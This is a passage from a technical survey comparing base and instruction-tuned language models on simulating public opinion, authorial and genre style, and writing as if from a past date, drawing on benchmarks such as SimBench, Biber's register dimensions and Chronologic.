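| Verbalised distribution | 55% | 30% | 15% | 0.05 | 70 |

The score is $100(1-0.46/0.167)$, or −176, for the token probabilities and $100(1-0.05/0.167)$, or 70, for the written percentages. These scores differ by 246 points even though the network is the same. The published version of the score instead divides by 0.335, the average distance between a uniform guess and people's answers on SimBench's broad-population questions, which gives less extreme scores of −37 and 85. Even so, a model could come near the top or near the bottom of the ranking depending on whether the researcher uses its token probabilities or its written percentages.

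Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the two tasks on three matched pairs. They used 59 questions about economic issues from a 2019 Pew survey, and asked about the American public and six groups within it, such as Democrats and Protestants. In the task they call emulation, the model played a survey participant and answered each question 100 times in its own words. A second language model then assigned each reply to one of the survey's four options. In estimation, the model directly wrote the percentage for each option.

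A uniform guess had an average TVD of 0.271 from the human answers, which makes it possible to convert the results to SimBench's scale:

| Pair | Base, emulation | Tuned, emulation | Base, estimation | Tuned, estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 3 | −69 | 13 | 21 |
| Olmo 3 32B | −1 | −58 | 18 | 32 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8 | −37 | −3 | −5 |

This experiment reproduces the conclusions of both earlier studies. When the base model emulates and the tuned model estimates, which is close to SimBench's procedure, the tuned model does better in the two larger pairs and worse in the smallest. When both models emulate, the base model does better every time by more than 40 points, which agrees with Spectrum Suite. The two studies are therefore compatible, since post-training can improve a model's estimate of public opinion while making its own answers less representative.

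The base models succeeded at emulation only in relative terms, as two of the three were barely distinguishable from a uniform guess. However, they beat a uniform guess in 20 of 21 cases on the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps the misplaced probability must be moved along an ordered scale. Their errors therefore mostly fell on neighbouring answers, such as "somewhat" in place of "very".

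The prompts also differed, since base models received an interview transcript and tuned models received an instruction. The tuned models were sampled at a higher temperature, 1.5, which should have made their replies more varied. Even so, their replies had 8 to 14 times as much overlap in two-word sequences as the base models' replies. The automatic assignment of replies to options agreed with a human annotator in 74% of cases, which adds noise to all the emulation results.

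GPT-4o shows the same split. On 100 questions from OpinionQA, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compared asking the model once for percentages with the usual simulated survey, which collects one answer for each of 100 demographic profiles. The percentages had an average TVD of 0.22 from Pew's results, and the simulated survey had 0.46. Given the same question and profile 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. Using the profiles of real respondents did not reduce the simulated survey's error.

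On the 25 questions where GPT-4o's written percentages were worst, its simulated answers were even worse (0.494 against 0.339), so lack of knowledge does not explain the simulated survey's failure. The simulated answers also depended on how the question was presented. Varying the order of the options, the wording and the position of the profile cut the simulated survey's error from 0.46 to 0.36, although the profiles stayed the same. Random changes to spacing and punctuation barely reduced the error.

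That sensitivity also distorts the token-probability readout. If a model prefers the first option on a list, its probability for the letter A reflects the option's position as well as the opinion. Grief-Albert and colleagues chose free-text replies for this reason. They also tried first-token probabilities on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and at every size the base model was closer to the public than the tuned one.

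### Questions on which people disagree

Hu and colleagues also asked when tuning helps. They measured how divided people were on each question by normalised entropy, which is the entropy of the human answers divided by its maximum for that number of options. It is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when the answers divide evenly. With two options, a split of about 76/24 scores 0.8. The 50/30/20 split on the tax question scores 0.94.

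They grouped the questions by normalised entropy and averaged the gain in score from tuning over 13 matched pairs. Tuned models gained up to 40 points on the questions where people agreed most. The gain shrank on questions where people were more divided, reached zero at a normalised entropy of about 0.8 and was negative beyond that. The correlation between entropy and gain was −0.942.

The high correlation is between averages of many questions, so it makes the pattern look more dependable than it is for any one question. A regression on individual questions that also accounted for the dataset and the model explained only 17% of the variation in TVD. It still found that as human answers became more divided, base models' errors fell and tuned models' errors rose.

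Some of the base models' advantage on divided questions may not come from knowledge of public opinion. A model that always guessed a uniform distribution would do very well on evenly divided questions and badly where people agree, so its errors would follow the same slope. The base models in SimBench scored at most 16 points better than such a guess, and Llama 3.1 70B scored only 1 point better. A test could distinguish a model that hedges on everything from one that has learned which issues divide the public by using only divided questions and checking whether the model predicts which answers are somewhat more popular.

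Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of tuning's effect comes from narrower predictions. This method separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that does not. Here the intermediate variable was the entropy of the model's predicted distribution. Tuning lowered normalised entropy by about 0.11, and each unit of entropy accounted for 15.6 points, so narrower predictions lowered the score by 1.74 points. Everything else about tuning added 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72.

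Hu and colleagues suggest that the 6.46-point gain comes from better instruction following. That may be partly right, but in their data only the tuned models wrote percentages, so the figure also includes any gain from answering that way. The 1.74-point loss probably underestimates how much tuning narrows a model's own answers, because it is based on the tuned models' written percentages, and their token probabilities are likely to be much narrower.

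### What an accurate estimate shows

There is good reason to treat a verbalised distribution as real predictive knowledge. A model can't write reasonable percentages for thousands of questions about people in more than 130 countries without some information about what those people think. Memory of published results is unlikely to account for all of that information, because most of SimBench's data sits in academic archives, in file formats that web scrapers handle badly, and even the best models scored only about 60 on OpinionQA, whose results are among the easiest to find online. Across eight models, SimBench scores also correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

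Accurate percentages are enough for some kinds of simulation. If a model writes 55/30/15 for a multiple-choice question, a few lines of code can draw simulated respondents from that distribution. The model and code together then simulate a population's answers to that one question, even though the model alone might answer "favour" every time. *BehaviorBench* also reports that models which simulate a population well tend to describe it well.

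The opposing view is that a model can accurately report what percentage of people hold each opinion without being able to answer as those people would. "55/30/15" is a single output, which the model can produce with near certainty. Asking for percentages turns a question with many valid answers into one with a single best answer, and post-training improves performance on that kind of question. The high score is therefore not evidence that the model can write what an undecided voter would say about the tax.

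Separate percentages also don't show which answers the same person tends to give together. Twenty questions with three options each allow about 3.5 billion combinations, and twenty sets of percentages don't show which of them are common. A researcher could ask for new percentages after each simulated answer, which would work for a questionnaire but not for a letter or a conversation, where nobody can list the options in advance.

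Token probabilities and sampled answers are the relevant evidence for conditionability as defined here, because they show how the model's output distribution responds to the prompt. Verbalised distributions help explain a failure on those measures, since the suppression hypothesis would predict accurate percentages alongside wrong answers. *Speak vs. Know* measures how often the two readouts of one model disagree about the most likely answer. When they do, a temperature correction can't reconcile them.

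Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because a tuned model acts as one assistant playing each respondent in turn, so that every simulated person is the same character's impression of a different person. They acknowledge that tuning might instead lower the entropy of the output, and their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

### Conditioning on a group

A model can match a country's overall opinion and still be wrong about every group within it. Suppose a country consists of two groups of equal size, and 55% of one and 45% of the other support a policy. A model that estimates 95% and 5% still gets the national figure of 50% right.

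On SimBench, all five leading models scored between 1.3 and 4.6 points lower when simulating a specific group than when simulating the general population on the same questions. The loss was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and political affiliation (5.0), and smallest for age (1.5) and gender (1.2). Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most, so typical losses are probably smaller. All five models were tuned, so these figures cannot show whether tuning caused the losses.

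Grief-Albert and colleagues' experiment had six groups, so for each pair they could compare the distance between the model's two distributions with the distance between the two human ones. Tuning made the models' answers vary more with the group but reproduce the real differences between groups less accurately. Those differences were about 70% of their real size in the base models and roughly twice their real size in the tuned models. Base models were also better at identifying which groups differ most from each other, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, against 0.35 to 0.59 for tuned models.

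Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *WHEN SYNTHETIC USERS FAIL*, found similar exaggeration in four tuned models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave the models profiles of real respondents to two surveys, the American General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Then they calculated how much of the variation in answers a demographic trait explains:

$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{total variation}}$$

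Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but they explained up to 67% among simulated Americans. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for people and 60 to 69% for the models. More capable models exaggerated the link to political views at least as much as the smallest one.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite problem in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*. They asked three tuned models to generate opinions that people with various demographic traits might hold. On half of the 16 questions, the models expressed the same view whatever the trait. For example, they always supported the government's right to use video surveillance in public places. Yu and colleagues blame RLHF for entrenching certain views, but they did not test any base models.

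A collapse onto the most likely answer could produce both caricature and uniformity. If a model always gives each group's majority answer, groups at 55% and 45% support move to 100% and 0%, and the gap between them grows from 10 percentage points to 100. Groups at 80% and 60% both move to 100%, and the gap disappears. Which result a study finds would then depend on the questions it includes.

Collapse can't fully explain the exaggeration, however. Chen and colleagues also asked for a probability for each option instead of a single answer, which lets the model express variety, but the exaggeration remained. For Sonnet 4.6 on the American survey, the median excess in $\eta^2$ was 0.08 with single answers and 0.10 with probabilities. The model's stated beliefs about groups were too extreme, so a verbalised distribution does not fix this error.

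Asking for probabilities improved the overall match. On the American survey, it reduced the JS divergence from 0.06–0.09 to 0.01–0.02. A team that checked only the divergence would conclude that the simulation was excellent and misjudge how sharply the public divides on banks.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with a similar profile. No model predicted individuals' answers more accurately than the table. On the American survey, the best models tied with it at about 59% accuracy. On the World Values Survey, the models' single answers were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table's. The table had an advantage because it used half the survey's real answers, which a researcher with a new question would not have. The result is most relevant to teams that already have survey data and hope a model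 will add to it.

Such data can also correct a model. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) prompt a model with many invented profiles and choose weights that make the combined answers match known survey results. They then apply the same weights to new questions from the survey. This improved on ordinary prompting by 41%. The method only needs the model to give different answers for different profiles, because the weights supply the right proportions.

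## Writing as a given author or in a given genre

Free text, unlike a survey question, has no table of real frequencies to compare a model with. Researchers often use a continuation test instead. They split a human text in two, give the model the first part, and compare what it writes with the real second part. The model should use features such as slang, long words and the past tense about as often as the author did, but it doesn't have to reproduce the author's words, which nobody could predict.

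A continuation test needs no probabilities, so it works on closed models, where perplexity usually can't be measured. It also shows how a model performs when its context includes several hundred words of its own output. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which features of the text to compare.

### Biber's six dimensions

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, by Jiří Milička, Anna Marklová and Václav Cvrček, takes its features from an established method in linguistics. In 1988, the linguist Douglas Biber measured 67 features of English texts and looked for groups of features that rise and fall together. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, are both common in stories and rare in contracts. Biber reduced the features to six dimensions of register, the kind of language that suits a situation such as conversation or news reporting.

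The table shows the two ends of each dimension and how most models' English continuations differed from the real ones.

| Dimension | One end | Other end | Common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, as in conversation | Informational | Towards informational |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | Small |
| 3 | Reference that depends on the situation ("here", "later") | Explicit reference | Towards explicit, often strongly |
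| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral | No common direction reported |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | Towards non-abstract |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot, as in speech | Tightly integrated | Small |

Milička and colleagues tested 16 models on texts from a corpus of contemporary British English that ranges from news to romance. Each model continued a text from its first 500 words. For each dimension $d$, the researchers subtracted the model continuation's score from the real continuation's score and averaged these differences over all the texts.

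Human texts also change as they go on. In this corpus, the second parts scored 1.5 points lower on the first dimension than the first parts, which means that they were more informational. The benchmark therefore divides each average difference by the standard error of the difference between the two human parts, and combines the six results into one overall score:

$$b_d=\frac{\text{average of (real}_d-\text{model}_d)}{\text{standard error of (second part}_d-\text{first part}_d)},\qquad B=\sqrt{b_1^2+\dots+b_6^2}$$

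Lower values of $B$ are better. Each $b_d$ measures a shift in standard errors, which shrink as the number of texts grows. With 400 texts, the standard error is a twentieth of the standard deviation, so a $b_d$ of 40 is a shift of two standard deviations, not 40. Doubling the number of texts would raise every model's score by about 41% even if the models wrote exactly as before. The scores can therefore be used to rank models on one corpus but are hard to compare between corpora.

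### Llama 3.1, davinci-002 and the added instruction

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B had the best overall score in English. Its average shift was about as large as the shift between the two parts of the human texts. The much older davinci-002 also did very well, especially on the third dimension, where most models failed. However, its shifts on the first, second and fourth dimensions were statistically significant. The tuned Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, which clustered at about −30 on the first dimension and 7.5 on the fourth.

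In one example, the human text is a memoir whose author reflects on how she used to say "hope so". The base Llama continued in the same plain, self-questioning voice. GPT-4.5 piled up adjectives, calling hope "brave, grounding, life-giving", and then introduced a husband who had caught the virus.

However, the base models received only the text, while the researchers also told the tuned models to continue it "in the same manner and style" for at least five thousand words. They added this instruction because tuned models tended to treat the text as a task, for instance by summarising it or answering questions in it. An instruction alone can change a model's style considerably. When GPT-3.5 Turbo received ChatGPT's long standard instructions instead of the short request, it wrote more like GPT-4 than like itself with the short request. Some of the gap between the base and tuned Llama could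 therefore come from the prompt.

The base models' advantage also depends on the language. Neither version of Llama 3.1 produced usable Czech, and davinci-002 was unreliable too. The best Czech score, from Claude 3 Opus, was close to 40, about as bad as the worst English scores. Part of this difference may come from the scale, since the Czech version uses a different corpus and eight dimensions instead of six. But some models also failed on every dimension in Czech, which never happened in English.

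### When an average hides the response to genre

A model that doesn't respond to genre can look faithful when judged by its average shift. Suppose half the texts are stories that score +10 on the first dimension and half are official reports that score −10. One model writes everything 5 points too low, at +5 and −15. Another writes everything at 0, whatever the genre. The first model has an average shift of 5 points, while the second has an average shift of zero and a perfect $b_1$, even though its stories and reports score the same.

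Milička and colleagues plotted each text separately for several models, which reveals such cases. They compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a version that continues plain text, though both had been trained with RLHF. On the first two dimensions, the versions differed mainly in fiction and were similar in news and academic prose, so an average over all genres would understate the difference in fiction.

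A slope would summarise these plots better than an average. If the real continuations of two texts differ by 10 points and the model's differ by only 4, the slope is 0.4. A realistic target is the slope between the first and second parts of the human texts, which is less than 1 because the first part does not perfectly predict the second. Comparing a matched pair of base and tuned models would show whether tuning moves the model away from that target.

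### Grammar and vocabulary in matched pairs

The individual features behind the dimensions show more concretely what tuning changes. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. They used 12,000 human texts in six categories, including fiction, academic writing and speech. Each model was given about 500 words of a text and asked to write 500 more in the same style, tone and diction.

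GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "leaning on his agility, he dances around the ring", 5.3 times as often as the human authors. It used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction") 2.1 times as often, and passives without an agent about half as often. The tuned Llama models also overused participial clauses and nominalisations, while the base models were much closer to human rates. The larger Llama models wrote in much the same style as the smaller ones.

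These results fit the shifts in the other benchmark, because nominalisations are a sign of explicit reference on Biber's third dimension and agentless passives are a sign of abstract style on his fifth. A model that uses more nominalisations and fewer agentless passives will move in the directions that Milička and colleagues observed. Since Reinhart and colleagues worked with different texts and mostly different models, the agreement makes it less likely that either result comes from an odd choice of corpus.

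Vocabulary gives clearer evidence that tuned models respond too little to genre. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts, though fiction was only one of the corpus's six categories. Reinhart and colleagues note that such words are unremarkable in a novel but conspicuous in a news report or an academic article. The words that base models overused look more like accidents. Llama 3 8B used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, mainly because one document repeated it 308 times.

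The base models' writing was also distinguishable from people's. A simple classifier, which adds up evidence from each feature separately, distinguished base Llama text from human text with about 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For the tuned models, its accuracy was typically 93 to 98%. More complex classifiers, which also use combinations of features, did better than the simple one on the base models. The results exclude nearly a third of the original texts, because at least one model refused or wrote too little, so they may miss some of the worst failures.

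### Overlap with human writing

Two cruder measures don't require a theory of style. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared continuations of the same openings by humans, base models and tuned models in five kinds of text. They kept only model outputs within 20% of the length of the human continuation.

Their first measure was verbatim overlap with an index of about 600 billion tokens of mostly human text from before 2023. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in the index. Overlap density is the average length of these runs.

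| Kind of text | Human | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| News articles | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Creative fiction | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

The order was human, base, tuned in every domain, but the human figures are partly an artefact of what the index contains. It includes the essay website that supplied the college essays, a large collection of scientific papers, and years of Reddit posts, the source of the fiction. Some of the human continuations are therefore probably in the index. Runs of ten or more matching words covered 65% of the words in the human abstracts, which would be extraordinary for text outside the index.

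As with perplexity, weaker memorization of source documents could explain some of the gap between base and tuned models. Opinion pieces are the best check because the index has no source that closely matches them. Tuning lowered the density there by only about 6%. The direction is the same as in the other domains, but the effect is small enough that the larger gaps in those domains shouldn't be read as purely stylistic.

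### What AI detectors measure

The other measure was the share of texts that AI detectors labelled as machine-written. Pangram, the most accurate detector in the study's own checks, flagged 98.5% of tuned outputs and 9.2% of base outputs, while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that did not flag tuned text more often than base text, and it also had a higher rate of false alarms on human text.

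Prompt format explains some of this gap as well. The base models received the first 75 to 100 tokens of the human text. The tuned models received only the first 50, with an instruction to write, for example, a news article on the same subject that starts with those tokens. Their prompts therefore contained less of the author's prose and didn't ask them to match it. As a control, Anand and colleagues gave the base and tuned models in three pairs the same plain text. The detection rate was still higher for the tuned model, by 31 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B, 51 for Llama 3.1 8B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B.

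Selection may also have helped the base models. The researchers removed the base models' degenerate outputs, such as endless repetition, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rank the rest, so the 9.2% figure excludes the most obvious failures.

A low detection rate is weak evidence that a model matched its source. Developers have good reason to train detectors on the output of popular assistants, so text from base models could differ from human text in ways a detector never learned to pick up. A detector also isn't given the intended source, so if a model continued a scientific abstract as a convincing Reddit comment, the detector might well classify it as human. The 98.5% is good evidence that tuned models share recognisable habits, but a model with those habits could still respond strongly to genre or author.

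### Imitating an author from a few samples

Genre is fairly easy to match because the training data contains many examples of each genre. An unknown individual's style is harder to match. To test this, researchers give a model a few samples of someone's writing and a neutral summary of another text by the same person. The model writes the text from the summary, and authorship models trained on human writing judge the result. An attribution model picks the most likely author from a list, while a verification model decides whether two texts have the same author.

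Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) did this in *Catch Me If You Can?* for 400 people who wrote news, emails, forum posts or blogs. They tested six tuned models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The table shows how often the imitated author was among the attribution model's top five predictions for text by GPT-4o.

| Kind of text | Summary only | Summary and five samples | Author's real text |
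|---|---|---|---|
| News | 83.9% | 86.6% | 94.9% |
| Emails | 28.6% | 59.7% | 79.8% |
| Blogs | 17.2% | 39.4% | 95.5% |
| Forum posts | 18.8% | 27.1% | 89.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate personal style in structured formats such as news and email but struggle with blogs and forums. The conclusion is convincing for email, where samples of the author's writing closed about 61% of the gap in scores between text generated from a summary alone and the real text. It is weak for news, where GPT-4o scored 83.9% without any samples, probably because journalists cover distinct subjects and the summary reveals the subject. Adding samples closed only a quarter of the remaining gap, slightly less than for blogs.

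The verification scores have a similar problem. All six models scored about 95 to 97% on news, although the verification model was only 89% accurate on human texts. The test for generated text contained only pairs meant to match, so a verifier that always output "same author" would have given every model 100%. Pairing each imitation with another author's text on the same subject would show how much of the score reflects the author.

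Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how subject matter affects authorship attribution in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*. Their attribution model matched real scientific abstracts to the correct author 53.2% of the time, where chance was 0.5%. It still scored 31.0% on abstracts that a language model had written from outlines of the same papers, without any information about the author. When a model imitated an author's style on somebody else's paper, the score fell to 0.3%. Either the imitation failed on unfamiliar subjects or the attribution model relied so heavily on the subject that it couldn't recognise the style.

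In the 2025 study, raising the number of samples from two to ten barely improved accuracy. Samples on the same subject as the target text made attribution worse, perhaps because they showed less of the author's range.

### Different for each author, close to none

In *PERSONALBENCH*, Sawant (2026) measured the similarity of two texts as the cosine of the angle between their vectors from LUAR, a network that places texts by the same author close together. Qwen3 32B wrote as 50 bloggers in four ways: from a summary alone, with five samples, with a written profile of the blogger's style, and with samples that contrasted the blogger with others.

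Real posts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, and posts by two different bloggers averaged 0.626. The model's imitations scored between 0.484 and 0.508, so they were less similar to the target blogger's posts than a different blogger's posts were on average. Adding five samples to the summary raised the score by only 0.024.

Yet the model did write differently for each blogger. LUAR rated two imitations of the same blogger as more similar than two imitations of different bloggers about 92% of the time. Some of this could be due to subject matter, since each blogger's summaries came from their own posts. The imitations were also slightly closer to the right blogger than to a wrong one, at 0.497 against 0.459. The model therefore responded somewhat to the target author but imitated them with very low fidelity. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual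 Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews imitating human authors, and each model's reviews likewise formed a separate cluster.

The comparison with strangers puts the model at a disadvantage because the bloggers all wrote in the same medium between 1999 and 2004. Any two of them share habits that a model might miss for reasons unrelated to personal style. People writing from the same summaries today would be a fairer baseline.

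Sawant also had another language model list five style traits for each blogger and check the imitations for them. Imitations based on a written profile showed 54% of the traits, while the bloggers' own posts showed 43%. The imitations probably scored higher because the profile and the checklist both came from a language model summarising the same person's posts, so following the profile could raise the score without making the writing more like the blogger's.

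Neither the 2025 study nor *PersonalBench* tested matched pairs, so both show limits of tuned models, not losses that tuning caused.

### The author-swap test

None of these studies measured how much an author's earlier texts help a model predict that author's next one. Log-loss on a real text would measure this without a style classifier or a judge. The control is to replace the earlier texts with another author's and score the same text again.

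*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) shows why a control of this kind matters in conversation. The study measured how often eight matched pairs of base and tuned models reused grammatical patterns from the previous speaker's turn. The tuned model reused more in every pair, but tuned models' replies also shared more patterns with turns from unrelated conversations, so the higher reuse alone doesn't show a stronger response to the speaker. For base models, the odds of a shared pattern were about 3.2 times as high with the real previous turn as with an unrelated one; for tuned models, they were about 2.4 times as high. When Eberstadt held constant the number of distinct patterns in a reply, the tuned models' odds of reuse were about 40% lower than the base models'.

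That study changed only the turn used for comparison, whereas an author-swap test would change what the model reads. Let $y_a$ and $y_b$ be new texts by authors $a$ and $b$, let $E_a$ and $E_b$ be samples of their earlier writing, and let $L(y\mid E)$ be the log-loss per token on $y$ after the model has read $E$. The author gain is

$$G=\tfrac12\Bigl[L(y_a\mid E_b)-L(y_a\mid E_a)+L(y_b\mid E_a)-L(y_b\mid E_b)\Bigr]$$

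$G$ is positive if each author's samples help most with that author's own text. It uses both texts because one set of samples may be more useful than the other regardless of who wrote the text. If $E_a$ lowers the loss on every text by 0.1 more than $E_b$ does, the first difference rises by 0.1, the second falls by 0.1, and $G$ stays the same.

A third condition without any samples separates the author from the genre. Another author's samples still indicate the genre, format and period, so whatever they save does not depend on the individual. Here are invented figures for a matched pair, averaged over many authors:

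| | No samples | Another author's samples | Same author's samples | Gain from any samples | Extra gain from the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.00 | 2.80 | 2.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Tuned model | 3.60 | 3.30 | 3.28 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The tuned model has lost four fifths of the gain that is specific to the author, even though its total gain from the author's samples is slightly larger than the base model's, 0.32 against 0.30. Most of its gain comes from learning what kind of document to expect. A test that didn't swap in a stranger's samples would miss this loss, and the tuned model would seem to learn from examples at least as well as its base. For the base model, the right author's samples make a real text of 500 tokens $e^{50}$ times as probable as a stranger's samples do, while for the tuned model the factor is only $e^{10}$.

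The two authors should write about the same subjects in the same genre and period, or $G$ will mostly measure topic, as the attribution scores did. As with perplexity, both models need the same plain text and their own fitted temperatures, and the test texts should be newer than the training data and by obscure authors. Swapping samples between genres instead of authors, while keeping the subject constant, would measure the response to genre in the same units.

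## Writing from a given date

The author-swap test keeps the period constant and changes the writer. Conditioning on a date is harder because vocabulary, knowledge and manners all have to change together. An 1888 medical textbook describes "the ventricular stroke" as the "real cause" of blood flow, while a modern language model's output describes the heart's contraction as its "primary driver". Both words existed in 1888, but the phrase "primary driver" was rare before 1960. The phrase also allows for other causes, which the textbook's wording does not.

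Facts and attitudes change too. An encyclopedia of 1910 places Alsace in Germany and might attribute beri-beri to a fungus. Descriptions of distant countries often included generalisations about race. Researchers can compare a model's output with surviving texts, and they need to, because no living reader can reliably judge from how a paragraph sounds whether it could date from 1910.

### Prompting and fine-tuning for 1914

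In 2025, Underwood and colleagues also tested whether more examples would help GPT-4o continue books from 1905 to 1914. They used a classifier to date the continuations and real passages, then compared the two sets of dates. The JS divergence between them was 0.310 with one period passage in the prompt and 0.350 with twenty, so the extra examples did not help. For GPT-1914, the divergence was 0.006.

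Fine-tuning worked much better on this measure. After training on about 2,000 passages and their real continuations, GPT-4o-mini had a divergence of 0.002. But the classifier had learned to predict dates, probably from coarse features of style, and its training didn't penalise it for giving an early date to modern ideas in old-fashioned prose. A writer in 1913 imagined sunrise on the moon as richly coloured, because nobody had seen photographs of a world without air. A fine-tuned model could describe the same scene as a black sky over grey dust, and if the prose sounded Edwardian, the classifier might still date the passage to 1913.

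The researchers therefore chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini again on questions that the passages answered. Experts saw each real passage alongside unlabelled answers from three models, and picked the one they thought was real. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and the original GPT-4o-mini's 4%. If the fine-tuned model's answers had been indistinguishable from the real passages, experts would have chosen each about 43% of the time.

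The small amount of training required suggests that the original model already had much of what it needed to imitate the period. In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) found related evidence in Qwen2.5 14B. They identified patterns of internal activity associated with different eras of English and added them to the base model's activity as it read. Perplexity on a historical text was relatively low when the added pattern matched the text's era. Their last era runs from 1700 to the present, so the result can't show whether the model distinguishes 1884 from 1914.

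### Keeping later knowledge out

A stated date should also stop a model from using later knowledge. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told three tuned models to behave as if their knowledge ended on a given date. The models changed their answers appropriately on about 82.5% of questions about facts and 70% of questions about word meanings, but on only 19.2% of questions where a later event had affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them.

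Reasoning models did better on these indirect questions: DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.3% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 15.2% under the same prompt. Yet *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that telling GPT-4o to think step by step cut its rate of correct answers from 50.5% to 25.1%. Asking it to restate its cutoff before answering raised the rate to 64.6%. They suggest that open-ended reasoning brings up the facts the model is supposed to ignore.

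These percentages depend heavily on the choice of questions. On the same measure and with the same basic prompt, GPT-4o succeeded on 14.4% of indirect questions in the first study and 56.7% in the second, which kept only questions that every model could answer correctly without a cutoff. The tests also measure how well a model follows an instruction more than how well it predicts text from the period.

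### Questions and frames in Chronologic

*Chronologic*, which Underwood and colleagues published in September 2026, tests style, knowledge and social context together. Its 866 questions draw on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. In 359 questions, the model fills in a missing phrase or sentence (a cloze task). In another 273, it writes a short passage or a line of dialogue. The remaining 234 test knowledge, inference or the ability to recognise that nobody at the time could have known the answer.

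Every question comes with a frame that names a date and a kind of source. One asks how central Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, according to a 1922 history by the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu. The real passage credits Indians, who had founded the Hindu College before Macaulay wrote his minute on education. One of the wrong options, from an 1882 British colonial report, credits Macaulay. Both are authentic period prose, so a model has to use the frame to choose between them.

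The researchers avoided famous authors to reduce the risk that models had memorised the texts. As a check, they removed obscure names from 60 passages and asked four models to restore them. The models got none right in 240 attempts.

### Two ways of scoring

The likelihood path applies to open models. It compares the per-token probability a model gives the real answer with those it gives several wrong options. The main result is a Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between each option's probability and its true value, which is 1 for the real answer and 0 for a wrong one.

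All seven models scored between 0.1574 and 0.1628. If the score averages the squared differences over the options, splitting the probability evenly among five options would score 0.16, so even the best model was barely better than an even split. Averaging per token may hide larger differences, since small advantages add up over a long answer.

On the free-generation path, the model writes its own answer. For 520 simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks whether the answer is at least as good as the real one. The other 346, which include all the generation tasks, receive partial credit. Claude Sonnet 5 compares the answer with each real and wrong option in turn, and a Bradley–Terry model converts the results into a strength $\theta$ for each text:

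$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

The strengths, which work like Elo ratings in chess, are then converted into scores, with the average real answer set at 90. In one question, an American army engineer of 1861 discusses whether rifled guns will replace smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o's answer, which scored 15.9, said that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", which is probably too confident about the future for 1861.

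Two further scores measure style. For date fidelity, a classifier estimates when each answer was written, and the researchers rank its error among those for real passages of similar date and length. Real prose would produce ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1. If $W$ is the average distance of the model's ranks from an even spread (the Wasserstein distance) and $W_0$ is the distance expected for real prose by chance, the score is

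$$f=100\left(1-\frac{\max(0,\,W-W_0)}{0.5-W_0}\right)$$

A score of 100 means the dates are as accurate as those of real passages, and 0 means every answer falls at the same extreme. Human authenticity uses the same scale, but ranks each answer by a second classifier's estimate of how likely it is that a person of the period wrote it.

### Talkie before and after tuning

Talkie-1930 provides a matched pair of base and tuned models whose pretraining text was almost all from the period. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the base model, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1931. Levine and colleagues tuned it with SFT on questions and answers derived from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books, then DPO with Claude as the judge, and then more SFT on conversations between Claude and Talkie.

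| Measure in *Chronologic* | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood path** | | |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.1574 | 0.1593 |
| Cloze accuracy | 39.5% | 37.4% |
| Generation accuracy | 24.9% | 23.8% |
| Knowledge accuracy | 44.0% | 25.1% |
| **Free-generation path** | | |
| Cloze | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| Generation | 12.6 | 32.9 |
| Knowledge | 20.3 | 22.6 |
| Date fidelity | 54.4 | 87.7 |
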